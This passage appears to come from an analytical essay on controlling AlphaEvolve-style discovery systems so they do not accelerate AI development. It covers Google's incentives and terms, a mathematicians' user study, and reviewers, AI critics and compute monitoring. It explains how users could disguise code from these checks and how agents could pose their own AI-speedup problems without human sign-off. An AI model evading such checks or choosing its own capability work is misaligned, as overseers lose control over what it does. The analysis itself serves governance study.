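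At least six of the sixteen organizations used AlphaEvolve on some form of machine learning, including a retailer's demand forecasts and a model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing. Google picked these examples for an announcement, so they aren't a fair sample of its customers, but they show that a company can pose AI problems without any interest in advancing AI. Klarna, a payments company, wanted to train its own model faster and had no obvious reason not to.

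### How goals change during the work

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* that posing a problem is in practice a long series of decisions, whereas Premise 4 treats it as a single one. They gave 11 mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe access to AlphaEvolve for three months to work on any problems they liked, interviewed them, and analyzed their messages and experiments. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments in combinatorics, geometry and probability, several of which led to published papers.

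Most participants began with a rough description. An AI assistant turned it into a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluator, and the participant then corrected the draft. One participant hadn't thought much about the goal beforehand because it seemed easier to see what the assistant guessed. Participants typically ran short experiments, looked at what went wrong, changed the evaluator and started again, and only later let a search run for days.

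In one case, a participant wanted to cut all the edges of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat slices) as possible. The search stalled because the score was the number of slices, so a program that cut almost all the edges with five slices got no credit. The participant asked for partial scores but worried that cutting 99% of the edges was a very different problem from cutting them all. A member of Google's team suggested allowing missed edges but penalizing them heavily, so the final evaluator was partly Google's work. The assistant's advice also came from experts at Google, who had learned what works well with AlphaEvolve. For example, they had found that it does better on sphere packing when it improves the arrangement and the search method together.

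This makes it harder to say who set the problem. The mathematician chose the topic and judged the results, while the assistant wrote the evaluator and Google's staff helped reshape it. A problem could drift towards something useful for AI without anyone noticing or feeling responsible.

It also increases the total time needed to review problems. The 11 participants each started about 70 experiments a month. Around 150 people at Google used AlphaEvolve each month at the time. If they worked at the same rate, they would start more than 10,000 experiments a month, and at half an hour per review, the company would need over 30 full-time reviewers. Most experiments are small variations on earlier ones, so checking only the changes would take much less time. The participants also had no strict limits on computing, which probably made them start more experiments than most users would.

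### Why an AI developer won't decline

Mathematicians lose little under premise 4, because they want theorems and constructions, and a rule against timing code on AI chips would rarely get in their way. The premise matters for people who would gain from faster AI, including AlphaEvolve's owner.

Google designs the TPUs, runs the data centers, trains Gemini and sells computing to other companies, so it keeps the whole benefit of a faster kernel. If a training run costs $500 million (an assumed figure), a 1% saving is worth $5 million, and the same kernel saves money again on the next run. The search for the kernel took days. Any harm from faster AI progress would fall mostly on people outside the company, and a developer that held back would fall behind competitors that didn't.

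Google's use of AlphaEvolve on its own kernels, chips and data centers fits these incentives, so premise 4 is false for the problem setter with the most to gain. To make the premise true, someone would have to change what Google wants or take the choice of problems away from it.

### What Google's rules require of customers

Customers are easier to control because they need Google's permission, but Google has loosened the rules for access. In December 2025, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria told companies interested in the private preview to contact their Google representative, which gave Google a chance to ask what problem they wanted to solve. Now a license for Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for organizations, is enough, even if it is a trial license, according to Google Cloud's *Install and Configure AlphaEvolve*. The setup steps cover billing, user roles and software, and none of them requires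 customers to say what they want to optimize.

Customers who must meet certain US government security standards, including the Defense Department's, have no access to AlphaEvolve by default because it doesn't support those standards (Google Cloud, 2026). They can still request access. The restriction is about how Google handles data, not the purpose of the work.

Google invites problems from AI development. The sample requests in Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* include making a model's code faster and improving a loss function so that training converges better. One worked example is a search for the best settings for fine-tuning Gemma, Google's open-weight language model, on rented GPUs.

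Google Cloud's service terms restrict some AI work. The French version from November 2025, *Conditions spécifiques des Services*, covers the company's AI services in general. Customers may not use these services or their output to develop a similar or competing product, or to create or improve models similar to Google's. Google can immediately suspend a customer it suspects of a breach.

If Google enforced this rule, it would keep rival developers from using AlphaEvolve to build a competitor to Gemini, which is a large part of what a safety designer would want. But the rule protects Google's business, and Google itself remains free to do what the rule forbids. The rule also allows models unlike Google's, and Google advertises Klarna's project as a success. A faster kernel is harder to classify under the rule, because it makes a model cheaper to train without improving the finished model.

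Google has applied a broader rule to certain other services. Its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) prohibited using them "to develop machine learning models or related technology". The same rule for AlphaEvolve would exclude Klarna's project and the fine-tuning example. It would also exclude the DNA model and the demand forecasts, which do little or nothing to bring more dangerous AI closer.

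### Where possible controls fail

Any such rule depends on someone noticing a breach. In the cloud version, Google provides the language models, the database of programs and the software that writes the prompts. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the customer is responsible for the evaluator, which Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius say can run anywhere. Google receives only the scores, so a reviewer at Google can't check what they measure.

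Google's models have to read the programs, and code that trains a neural network is usually easy to recognize. A customer could disguise it by renaming everything and removing the comments, but that would hurt the search, because AlphaEvolve did worse in Novikov and colleagues' tests when the prompt left out background about the problem. Reading the programs could therefore catch many cases, at least until someone finds a disguise that avoids this problem. But Google's 2025 terms limit how long the company may keep prompts outside customers' accounts, so a review would have to happen while the search was running.

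Software could do part of the reading. In the interface that Bäuerle and colleagues tested, an AI critic checks each evaluator for loopholes before the search starts. A similar critic could look for uses in AI. The existing critic found common faults, but new loopholes still appeared often during the searches, even though the participants wanted it to succeed. Finding hidden purposes would probably be harder, because the users hiding them would want the critic to fail.

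A reviewer inside Google could easily see that an evaluator times Gemini's kernel on a TPU, but would have little authority to stop the work, because the reviewer works for the company that wants the kernel. Internal review can enforce a company's decision not to speed up AI, but it is of little use when the company has decided to speed it up.

Screening customers would mean refusing service to AI developers, or to anyone with a very large number of accelerators. This is simpler than judging each problem, but it would miss Klarna and Pebble, which aren't leading AI developers, and it wouldn't stop a university group or a supplier from finding a faster kernel and passing it on to an AI developer. It would also mean turning away AI companies that wanted help with problems unrelated to AI training, such as running a warehouse.

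An operator could also keep results secret. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* normally forbid customers to use preview products commercially or to show the output to anyone else. That rule doesn't fit AlphaEvolve's general release, since customers are supposed to put the results to work, and mathematicians have little use for a construction they can't publish. Secrecy also doesn't stop the owner from using the results. Google hasn't published the Gemini code, so other developers don't get the saving, but Gemini is still cheaper to train. For a safety designer, this is still better than giving every developer the same 1% saving.

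The most thorough control would be to take discovery systems away from AI developers and give them to an independent operator, such as a university consortium or a public laboratory. The operator would have no model of its own to train, so it would gain nothing from faster training. It would still need a strong language model and chips to run it on, and for now AI developers supply most of these. An open-weight model would reduce that dependence.

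Operators independent of AI developers may also have an interest in faster chips. Oak Ridge, a public laboratory, received early access to AlphaEvolve through a partnership between Google DeepMind and the US Department of Energy. It used the system to optimize GPU kernels for scientific computing that mix number formats of different precision. Such kernels multiply matrices and manage memory much as AI kernels do, so an independent operator would have to refuse a good deal of ordinary science or accept some spillover into AI.

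### Results that other people use

All these controls act on the person who poses the problem, but someone else may use the answer. FalconGEMM took its schemes from AlphaTensor's published results. Numerical analysts anticipated Muon's polynomials before the optimizer was invented, so they couldn't have declined to help with it.

A defender of the thesis can answer that a published scheme doesn't speed up anything by itself. FalconGEMM's developers had to turn the schemes into fast kernels, and they chose that problem because they wanted language models to run faster. On this reading, two parties chose problems, and the choice made by FalconGEMM's developers accounts for the contribution to AI.

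That saves the thesis as an explanation but makes it less useful for control. An operator can ask whoever first set the problem for a promise, but it can't identify everyone who might use the result later. The gains from unplanned uses have been small so far, which limits the damage. An operator worried about such gains could delay publishing results on a few subjects, such as matrix products, though this would hold back mathematics somewhat.

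### Copies without a gatekeeper

Controls on AlphaEvolve also don't apply to people who run a free system such as OpenEvolve. Du and colleagues built their kernel optimizer on OpenEvolve, so AI developers already use open systems for the problems that AlphaEvolve's operator might refuse.

This objection does not refute the thesis and may even strengthen it, because when anyone can have a capable search program, the important difference between users is what they ask for. But controls that depend on a single operator would not work in that situation.

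Computing power is harder to copy than software. If testing each candidate takes 100 chip-hours, 1,000 full tests take 100,000 chip-hours, or about six weeks on 100 chips. A government or a cloud company could watch for searches on that scale. They would catch the more important ones, since finding better training methods requires training networks. They would miss searches that need little computing, such as a kernel search that runs on a single GPU. Klarna's project shows that improving a training program doesn't always take huge tests either. If Klarna used 100 machines at once, its tests can't have taken much more than eight hours each on average.

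### Systems that pose their own problems

The division between choosing a problem and solving it is also becoming less clear. Google offers instructions that let a coding assistant design, run and monitor an AlphaEvolve experiment, then put the best result into the user's code. The user only has to ask for a faster model, and the assistant decides which function to improve and how to score it.

An agent with a broader task could choose the problem itself. If told to reduce the cost of a training run, it could measure where the time goes, pick the slowest kernel, write an evaluator and start a search. No person would have a chance to decline the kernel problem, because the agent would have posed it. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people have strong economic reasons to turn tools into agents, because a system that chooses its own steps gets more done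 than one that waits for instructions. The mathematicians' experience suggests the same, since they valued not having to write the code and several tried ideas they would otherwise have left alone.

A person still sets the agent's goal, even when the agent chooses the specific problems to solve. Someone who asks for cheaper training has clearly chosen to help AI. Requests such as "reduce our computing bill" are harder to judge, because they may lead an agent to a better kernel even though the person never thought about AI. Controls then have to cover what the agent is allowed to change and test, since the request alone doesn't show whether the work will help AI.

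### What restricting knowledge still does

A system that chooses AI problems for itself has to know that they exist. An agent with no knowledge of neural networks could still find a slow kernel by timing a program it was given. It would be much less likely to think of testing a new optimizer, or to notice that a result about polynomials could improve one. Restricting a system's knowledge therefore becomes more useful when the system takes over choosing the problems, because it then needs knowledge that a person used to supply.

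A system with restricted knowledge is also harder to misuse when people do set the problems. To get faster code from AlphaTensor, researchers had to know which operation to speed up and how to build the software around the search. Someone using AlphaEvolve with an assistant may need to write only a one-sentence request.

How much this restriction slows developers down depends on what they already know. A small company without kernel engineers might never get useful results from a system limited to mathematics. Google's engineers could supply the missing knowledge themselves, or do work like the block-size rule by hand, though more slowly. So the restriction holds back those who would have contributed least to AI progress, while the leading developers lose some time.
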